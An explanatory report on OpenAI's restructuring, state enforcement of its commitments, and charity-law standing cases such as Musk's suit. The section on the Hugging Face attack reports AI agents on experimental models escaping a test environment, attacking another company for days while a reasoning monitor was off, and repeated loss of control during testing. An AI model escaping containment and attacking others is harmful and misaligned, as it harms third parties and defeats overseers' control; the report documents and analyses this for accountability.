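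Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit gave up most of its profit interest and valuable control rights for far too little. He thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete. That seems too high for the final deal, since the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board. But it lost its earlier right to govern artificial general intelligence, except through its power over safety decisions and directors. Microsoft's license used to exclude such technology. Now Microsoft keeps some rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after OpenAI develops artificial general intelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

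Little of the evidence that the price was fair is public. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Moelis analyzed the deal for Delaware, but Jennings's announcement does not give Moelis's conclusions or the size of the stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write that no independent appraiser confirmed the charity received fair value. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wants more shares for the charity, and their claim may overlook Moelis's private work. But no appraisal is public, and in May 2026 the coalition was still asking Bonta to order one.

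### The arguments over the settlement

Jennings argues that the deal puts safety first while letting OpenAI remain a leading innovator and become one of the world's largest nonprofits. California Attorney General Bonta stressed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had obtained concessions to keep charitable assets in charitable use, make safety a priority and keep OpenAI in California.

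OpenAI argues that its mission required the change. Its lawyers pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 to support its AI work, and Google $75 billion. They wrote that if OpenAI could not raise similar sums, companies without a charitable mission would control the technology. This is a reasonable argument for giving investors ordinary shares, but it does not show that 26% was the right stake for the charity.

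Not For Private Gain still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan and gives the attorneys general much of the credit. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, EyesOnOpenAI commended Bonta for listening to its concerns but remained worried about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation of its assets. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

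Weissman rejects the arrangement altogether. He calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The board tried when it fired Altman in 2023, but its failure mostly supports Weissman's point. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets, including control of the company, to independent charities. If they refused, he wanted the money, at least, to go to someone else.

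Weissman's second proposal resembles the Blue Cross of California settlement. It would have protected the money from a conflicted board, but a separate grant-making charity with $100 billion could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. His first proposal would have dealt with both problems, but a judge would have had to take a $500 billion company away from the people running it, which was a lot to ask.

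### What would a court have done?

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the petition's main claims had no legal basis. They wrote that the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. They said the nonprofit had received fair value in 2019, based on an independent valuation. They also said the new plan involved no sale or change of control, and that California's hospital law did not apply. They therefore saw no grounds for moving the assets to other charities. They called Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025 a sham by a competitor and said it was not evidence of the nonprofit's value.

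The petitioners thought a court could halt the restructuring and transfer the nonprofit's assets, because the nonprofit had already failed to protect them. Obsolete reports that legal experts generally believed OpenAI had to prove that the change would advance its mission. The judge in Musk's lawsuit had indicated that she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. Obsolete concludes that the attorneys general could have tried to block it but chose not to. They might not have won, though. In March 2025 the same judge refused Musk's request to halt the change before trial.

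After the settlement, Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Not For Private Gain. In her announcement, she described a long negotiation but did not estimate how a trial would have gone.

The states' case was probably strongest against the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, a charity founded to make sure a technology turns out well would have given up control of it and made grants instead. This closely resembled the Queen of Angels charity's plan to lease out its hospital and open clinics. OpenAI dropped the plan before either state sued. Once the nonprofit was keeping control, its directors could argue much more plausibly that the details were theirs to decide.

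The outcome of a court challenge to the price would have depended partly on which side had the burden of proof, and that would have depended on whether most of the directors were independent. A judge who found the price too low could have blocked the deal or ordered more shares for the charity, but would have been less likely to design a safety committee or schedule quarterly meetings, so the attorneys general may well have obtained more on governance by negotiating than they would have at trial. On price, however, a trial could have forced OpenAI to show how its advisers valued the caps.

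## Has OpenAI been held to its commitments?

OpenAI has kept most of the restructuring promises that outsiders can check. The promises about safety are harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the contracts behind them. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, Delaware and California issued subpoenas, and California sued. The laws cited on the first page of California's complaint apply to any business, charitable or not.

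### The record, promise by promise

Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 OpenAI commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially breached and one as partly kept, and it could not yet rate the other three.

The table simplifies those ratings and adds what happened later. The numbers are paragraphs of the California memorandum.

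| Commitment | What the public knows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California (1) | Still in San Francisco | Documented |
| Foundation appoints directors through Class N shares (2) | It still holds the shares | Documented |
| Same mission as before (3) | No change announced since the deal | Documented, but critics object |
| OpenAI Charter stays public (4) | Still on the website | Documented |
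| Committee can halt releases (11) | It has delayed models | Documented |
| Second Foundation-only director (14) | Appointed in September 2026 | Documented |
| Foundation directors' duties, charitable assets and approval of major changes (5–7) | No sign of a breach | Presumed |
| Committee's approval right and its chair's access to company meetings (9–10) | The contract is secret | Presumed |
| Meetings with the states, notice of major changes and directors' training (18, 19, 21) | No sign of a breach | Presumed |
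| Only the mission counts in safety decisions (8) | The rule exists, but directors' reasons are secret | Unknown |
| Resources for the Foundation (13) | No known oversight staff | Unknown |
| Committees of independent directors (16) | No public confirmation | Unknown |
| Independent majority on the company's board (15) | Only Altman is an employee, but others have business ties | Disputed |
| Measures to protect teenagers and others (12) | New protections, and lawsuits calling them inadequate | Disputed |
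| Annual public report (17) | None known by early December 2026 | Apparently late |

The states know more than the public about some of the presumed items. For example, Jennings and Bonta can tell whether OpenAI's executives have met with their offices every quarter, but nothing about those meetings is public.

Of the documented items, critics contest only the mission. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition writes in its October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also reports that the word "safely" disappeared then. But Not For Private Gain rates this commitment as kept. In April 2025, months before the deal, it quoted the purpose in the nonprofit's articles, which already had the wording OpenAI uses today. So OpenAI seems to have changed how it describes its purpose,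 but not the purpose a court could enforce.

### Two delayed models

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its power is testimony that Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay of models. He said its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

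Kolter said under oath that the committee makes the company wait, which partly answers Robert Weissman's earlier claim that the nonprofit's control was illusory.

But the public doesn't know when the committee asked for the two delays, why, or how long they lasted. The committee existed before the restructuring agreements, so one or both delays may have come before October 2025. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

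### The people who oversee the company

The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. By September it still had no chief executive. Its known hires work on grants and general operations, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the foundation's staff helps oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they may depend on the company's employees to tell them about problems.

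EyesOnOpenAI treats the lack of staff as a violation of the memorandum. That goes a little too far, because paragraph 13 lets the Foundation's board decide what the Foundation needs. If the board asks for nothing, OpenAI Group may be in full compliance.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, answered a question at the Musk trial about whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrow, and even Not For Private Gain agrees that the nonprofit does not have to do safety research itself. Still, his answer fits badly with OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which presents the Foundation as controlling the business and keeping the mission "at the center".

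Even as a grant-maker, the Foundation has started slowly. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about half of one percent of its stake in the company, which was worth close to $200 billion by September. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out about $10 billion a year.

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second Foundation-only director on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. EyesOnOpenAI calls the appointment the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move, since it came during the uproar over the July attack. The timing does look convenient, but the Foundation could have met the requirement with almost anyone who stayed off the company's board, and it chose an AI safety researcher.

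Christiano and Kolter are two of the Foundation's 11 directors. To remove one of the company's directors, they would need at least four more votes, all from people who also sit on the company's board. In July, OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to be featured on OpenAI's website.

Evidence from the Musk case raised more questions about the directors' independence. According to EyesOnOpenAI, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that was discussing a power deal with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine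 Altman's dealings before any share offering.

EyesOnOpenAI calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A personal stake does not by itself make a contract improper, and under Delaware law a contract is much easier to defend if disinterested directors approved it. But paragraph 15 lets the company's board judge its own members' independence, and that board includes Taylor, whose company Sierra is an OpenAI business partner.

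### The missing report and the secret contracts

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission was due by late October 2026 if the first year began when the restructuring closed. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and OpenAI does not appear to have released one by early December. OpenAI could perhaps argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. A few weeks' delay would be a small breach, but the report is one of the few commitments designed to let the public check whether OpenAI is keeping the others.

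The Not For Private Gain campaign wants the report to explain how the committee has used its authority, whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. However, a much less detailed report that mostly describes grants might still satisfy the agreement.

One request concerns an unusual promise in the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Paragraph 4 of the memorandum clearly requires only that the Charter stay on OpenAI's website, and it is still there. OpenAI has given little indication of how it would carry out the promise. This may soon matter, because Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial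 general intelligence by the end of the year.

OpenAI has not published three documents that would settle much of the argument about compliance: the contract that gives the committee its approval right, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and the agreement under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources. Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. For example, they cannot tell whether restarting training after an accident would need the committee's approval or whether the company could treat it as routine engineering.

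OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a description of its security procedures could help an attacker. That concern seems weaker for a clause that explains when a committee can vote.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

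This was the first serious test of OpenAI's safety promises. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. They resumed testing on July 7 after another problem, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

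That is strong evidence of poor safety work, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the agreements. Paragraph 8 limits what OpenAI Group's directors may consider when deciding safety questions. Employees made most of the decisions that have become public, and nobody outside the company knows whether the directors discussed the tests. To prove a breach, a state would probably need minutes or messages showing that directors weighed the cost of a delay against safety.

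The committee's role is equally unclear. Its job includes overseeing how OpenAI develops and releases models, which covers these tests. But its best-known power is to stop a release, and these models had not been released. If employees did not tell the committee about the warning signs, it had little chance to use its powers. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

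Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, although Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious. So a charity's control did not cause such accidents, but it also did not prevent the one at OpenAI, and preventing them is much of the reason for having a charity in control.

OpenAI's spokesperson said in August that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the findings, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day the research groups METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation of the agents' behavior. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law.

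### OpenAI's own safety rules

The agreements leave most of the detail to OpenAI's internal policies. The main one is the Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI has followed parts of it. In its September 1 statement, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified its new model Astra as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability and said it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had earlier paused some of Astra's training and testing.

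But the framework dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain found that the framework still had no safeguards for Critical models when OpenAI put Astra in that category. The framework also did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them. OpenAI can face penalties if it breaks the new policy, which mostly covers models it releases to outsiders. The older policy applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. This difference mattered two months later because the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal.

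Some critics think OpenAI has broken even the narrower rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but did not do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

EyesOnOpenAI also points out that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, including its Preparedness team shortly before the attack. It presents the closures as coming after the restructuring, but by its own account they took place over roughly two years, so some came before the agreements.

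### How the states responded

Before the attack, 42 state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and the protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The investigation, which became public in June 2026, concerned OpenAI's treatment of its customers.

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman on August 3 about the Hugging Face attack. Pennsylvania joined them, and the coalition believed OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Among other things, the state wanted the names of people at OpenAI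 who had raised safety concerns.

California and Delaware, the two states that had negotiated the restructuring, acted later. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena around the start of October. Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

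A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, which the quarterly meetings in the agreements may not do. California apparently needed subpoenas and still did not get the evidence it wanted. In the lawsuit he filed on November 16, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

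On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced a pilot program that gives outside assessors access to its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The program has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It is OpenAI's closest equivalent to the independent monitors in some hospital deals. But the restructuring agreements do not require the program, so a state could not use them to stop OpenAI from ending it.

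### Why California sued under ordinary law

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The first is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance law, which officials have traditionally used against hazards such as a polluting factory. It lets a court order whoever is responsible for a public danger to remove it. Here the danger would be how OpenAI tests powerful models.

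The caption and first eight paragraphs of the California Attorney General's complaint mention neither the charity's mission nor the memorandum. There, the Attorney General calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and argues that it must develop AI safely "like any business". In September 2025, by contrast, Bonta and Jennings had told OpenAI that its charitable mission required safe products and that they would enforce it.

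Bonta had practical reasons to choose ordinary law over the memorandum. To win under the memorandum, he would have to show that a decision concerned "safety and security", a term it does not define, and that directors or the committee had failed to do something the memorandum required. Under ordinary law, he can compare OpenAI's public statements with what happened to show that it misled people. The memorandum also binds only the nonprofit, while the unfair competition law applies to the company that ran the tests.

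The memorandum sets no penalty, but California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $200,000, which is almost nothing for a company of its size. If the court instead counts each customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million such customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

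Any penalty would reduce the charitable assets that Bonta also has to protect. If the Foundation paid, the full amount would come out of those assets. If OpenAI Group paid $1 billion, a Foundation with 26% of the shares would bear about $260 million of the loss. An order to improve testing would avoid most of this cost and do more for the mission.

Other states could bring a similar case. Florida's Attorney General had already sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in June under the state's consumer protection statute and the common law, even though Florida has no restructuring agreement with OpenAI. This suggests that California's special role as a supervisor of the charity helped Bonta less in his first lawsuit than the negotiations might have led one to expect.

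The attorney general may still be able to enforce charity law. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so a state can use it to pursue violations of other laws, possibly including charity law. He could also bring a separate case under the memorandum, in which he reserved the state's rights. The present lawsuit may help with that case, because the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could learn what the committee knew in June and whether directors put revenue ahead of safety.

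In a charity case, a court could consider replacing directors who had neglected the mission, or requiring the Foundation to hire its own safety staff. An order under nuisance law, by contrast, might fix the testing environment but leave the same people in charge of both boards.

### What a share offering could change

OpenAI is preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft of the necessary documents in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out an offering that year, saying the company had a lot of work to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the latest expected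 date as the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped in a larger deal.

Selling ordinary shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would keep its Class N shares. If OpenAI sold $20 billion of new shares at that valuation, a 26% stake would shrink only to about 25.6%.

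But other shareholders could more easily remove a director without the Foundation's support if its stake shrank. They now need about 90% of the votes they hold. That falls to 83% if the Foundation's share drops to 20%, and to 74% if it drops to 10%. The Foundation might sell many of its shares after an offering to pay for grants, and those sales could slowly weaken this protection.

The larger risk is a deliberate change to the Class N shares. Banks or large investors might say they would pay more if ordinary shareholders could elect some of the directors. The Foundation's board would have to agree to the change, after giving the states their 21 days' notice. A state that objected would have considerable leverage, because few investors want to buy shares in a company whose control is in dispute.

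The Safety and Security Committee's approval right comes instead from a contract between the Foundation and the company, which the people who sit on both boards could in principle agree to amend. The 21-day notice requirement does not clearly cover this contract, so California might learn of an amendment too late to prevent it. California could still sue if the amendment ended the approval right, because that would break paragraph 9 of the memorandum.

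A public share price would also make each safety decision more expensive. If the committee delayed a model and the shares fell by 5%, a company valued at $1.25 trillion would lose $62.5 billion in value, and a Foundation with a 26% stake would lose about $16 billion. Directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but the Foundation is a shareholder, and its money pays for charitable work. A director could argue that protecting $16 billion of future grants serves the mission. The agreements do not clearly rule out that argument.

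A proposed government stake could also reduce the charity's holding in OpenAI. OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the Trump administration 5% of their shares. If OpenAI issued new shares, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 24.7%, and every other investor's share would shrink in the same proportion. If the shares came from the Foundation, it would be left with 21%. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had not said which it intended.

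A public offering could at least reduce the secrecy. A company that sells shares to the public must describe who controls it and generally has to file its important contracts, so the public might be able to read the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

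## Can anyone else sue to enforce the purpose?

A few people besides the attorney general can sue a charity over its purpose, mainly its directors and, in some states, its donors. Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, and the case went to a three-week trial. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so no court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

### Why most people cannot sue

Defending a lawsuit costs a charity money that it could spend on its work. According to *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (Ellerin, 2001), New York's highest court wanted to prevent "vexatious litigation" by people with no tangible stake.

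Lawsuits could also conflict. A Hershey graduate might ask one judge to make the trust sell its chocolate shares, while a resident of the town asks another judge to forbid the sale. And a charity has less reason to settle with the attorney general if other people can still sue over the same deal.

These limits do the most harm when the attorney general misses a problem or chooses to tolerate it. California has more than 110,000 registered charities, and its attorney general told the state's Supreme Court that he could not "work alone" (Guerrero 2023, *Turner v. Victoria*).

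### Directors and trustees

In 1961 the board of a California college of osteopathy began turning it into a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the change and decided not to act, and he argued that only he could sue.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court sided with the three trustees. Justice Traynor, writing for the court, saw little risk of harassment because trustees are few and running the charity is their job. They are also in the best position to notice wrongdoing. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the legislature had given the task of enforcement only to the attorney general.

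Traynor also thought the attorney general had applied the wrong test. The office had concluded that the change would not harm the public interest, but a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them. Mike Fisher later applied a similar test at Hershey, defending the public at large rather than the school.

California's legislature has since written the wider rule into law. Under Corporations Code section 5142, those who can sue over a breach of charitable trust include the charitable corporation itself, its directors and officers, its members in some circumstances, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets.

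In California, a director who sues can continue the case even if the board then removes her. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued the other four directors in 2017 over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. Six months later the four reelected one another but not her. Two lower courts held that she had lost her right to continue the case. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, reasoning that otherwise directors could end a lawsuit against them by removing the director who filed it.

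*Turner* protects only directors who sue before they lose their seats. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who helped fire Sam Altman in 2023, left OpenAI's board within days without suing. Guerrero notes that the American Law Institute's rules on charities would also let some former board members sue if they lost their seats for trying to fix the problem.

If section 5142 covers OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, its two Foundation-only directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could sue the other directors. They know far more about the company than any outsider, but directors seldom sue their colleagues.

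### Donors

In 1971 R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised a New York hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center. In 1995, a year after his death, the hospital announced it would sell the center's building and move the patients into a hospital ward.

His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded to see the accounts. The hospital then disclosed that it had been moving money from the center's endowment into its general fund. She told the attorney general, who got the hospital to return nearly $5 million. But in 1998 his office agreed that the hospital could sell the building and give the center's fund only $1 million of the proceeds, so she sued.

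The attorney general's office first asked the court to dismiss her case. A newly elected attorney general then supported her appeal and negotiated a settlement that gave the center's fund all the net proceeds and the income it had lost. The settlement achieved most of what she wanted, but the office then argued again that she had no right to sue.

The appeal court ruled in 2001 that the widow could sue on behalf of her husband's estate, alongside the attorney general. At that stage, the court had to take her allegations as true. On that basis, Ellerin pointed out that the state had learned of the misused money from the widow, and had learned from her court papers that the hospital had closed its detox unit.

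Other states are more restrictive. Connecticut's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a donor who had not reserved a right to enforce a gift could not sue over it.

Ellerin reasoned that a donor who cannot gain financially will sue only out of a genuine interest in the gift. That seems right for Mrs. Smithers, but it doesn't fit a donor who owns a competing business.

### The Hershey alumni

Courts also let people sue if they have a "special interest" in a charity, meaning a stake that the general public does not share. In a 1981 Pennsylvania case, a chapel tried to evict the Valley Forge Historical Society, which had shared its building since 1918 and given large sums to enlarge it. The society could sue because it was about to lose its home.

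On paper, the Milton Hershey School Alumni Association had a weaker claim. School graduates and a former superintendent formed it in 1930 at Milton Hershey's request. Around 1990, the association came to believe that the trust was diverting resources from orphaned children. It complained to the attorney general and helped pay for the investigation that followed. The investigation concluded that the Hershey Trust Company was not acting consistently with the trust's intent.

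In 2002 the attorney general, the school and the trust company signed an agreement on how to run the trust. According to Pellegrini, who wrote the Commonwealth Court's majority opinion in the case, the agreement prohibited conflicts of interest and other conduct that might harm the children. In 2003 the same parties signed a new agreement that essentially rescinded the first.

The association asked the Orphans' Court to cancel the 2003 agreement and restore the 2002 one. It also asked the court to appoint a guardian and a temporary trustee for the case, so that someone other than the parties to the new agreement would represent the children and the trust. The court dismissed the case for lack of standing.

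In 2005 the Commonwealth Court reversed by four votes to three. It used a test with five considerations:

- how extraordinary the challenged acts and the requested remedy are;
- whether there is fraud or misconduct;
- whether the attorney general is available and effective;
- who benefits from the charity, and how they are related to it;
- the particular circumstances of the case.

The majority thought the association did well on this test. The trust had more than $5 billion and was serving fewer children, and the association had worked with the school for 70 years. The judges saw almost no risk of harassment because the alumni mainly wanted to know why the attorney general had given up an agreement that his own investigation had produced.

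The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed in *In re Milton Hershey School*. Eakin (2006), writing for the court, relied on the 1909 deed, under which children stop receiving the trust's benefits when they finish school. The deed did not mention the association or give it any role in the trust. Unlike the historical society, the association would lose nothing if the trust was badly run. Eakin called its concern "real and commendable" but refused to let graduates become a "shadow board".

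Attorneys general in several other states had urged the court to rule against the alumni, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007). They had an interest in the outcome because a ruling for the alumni could have exposed their own settlements to challenge.

The court's clear rule saves charities from the many long arguments about who may sue that a five-part test would produce. But the ruling is weak when the real complaint is with the attorney general's decisions, as Eakin wrote that the association's was. The trustees had signed the new agreement and were not going to challenge it, and the attorney general had signed it too. The alumni could lobby the attorney general or vote for someone else, but no judge considered whether the new agreement had left the children worse off.

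### Suing with the attorney general's permission

California and some other states let an attorney general authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue in the state's name. This could solve the problem of limited staff while keeping out frivolous cases.

Guerrero explains that in California, a relator must promise to pay all the costs of the case and might not recover legal fees even after winning. The attorney general can rewrite the complaint, take over the case, or drop it at any time. The process also doesn't help someone challenge a deal that the attorney general has already approved.

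### What Musk claimed

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024 as a donor. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent.

Musk argued that these gifts created a charitable trust whose main terms were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. In September 2017 he threatened to stop donating unless the other founders committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two months later Greg Brockman wrote in his private journal that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

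In 2019 OpenAI set the cap on investors' and employees' profits above $250 billion. It also moved its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new for-profit subsidiary. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

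OpenAI answered that Musk had given his money without conditions. Its lawyers said that he had supported a for-profit subsidiary himself and left because the other founders would not let him control it. They also pointed to the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company, which is a better response to a complaint about the charity's money than to one about its mission.

### Whether Musk could sue

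In March 2025, the judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring and called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) explained that Musk would have no standing without a trust.

In January 2026 she ruled that the case could go to trial. She relied on *Holt*, on a 2005 California decision that let a donor sue a university foundation over an endowed professorship, and on the American Law Institute's current rules for trusts, which expressly allow the person who created a charitable trust to enforce it. Giving some of his money through intermediaries did not deprive Musk of standing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

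This was a federal trial judge's reading of state law, so California's courts do not have to follow it. The list in section 5142 does not include donors as such, which gives OpenAI a reasonable counterargument if the question comes up again.

Neither of the attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring joined Musk's lawsuit. Delaware's Kathy Jennings told the court she was conducting her own review but did not take his side. In 2025 Rob Bonta's office in California declined to join because it did not see how the lawsuit served the public interest. Both had accepted OpenAI's new structure by the trial, so a victory for Musk could have undone a deal that the two states had spent a year negotiating.

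### What he asked for

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Musk's expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

The money would have compensated the charity but gone to the same organization Musk accused of abandoning its purpose. The other two requests were aimed at the mission, and they would also have badly damaged a competitor of Musk's AI company, xAI.

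### The verdict

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the case depended on what had happened and what he knew by August 5, 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has essentially "captured" OpenAI |
| **August 5, 2021** | **Three years before the lawsuit** |
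| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk said he realized that OpenAI had broken the trust only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. His 2020 comment made that hard to believe. But he had a partial answer, since there was no evidence that Altman had told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets.

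On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the claims at once.

Musk called the result "a calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision. Musk is right that nobody ruled on whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI broke it. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's claim that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

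Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). No ruling on an appeal was known by early December 2026.

### Do the same deadlines bind an attorney general?

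California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, rather than the three years Musk had. If the state's claim over the 2019 transfer arose in March of that year, the state has until March 2029 to sue. Some claims have a two-year limit after a charity gives notice of a deal. If that limit applies to the 2025 restructuring, those claims would expire in October 2027.

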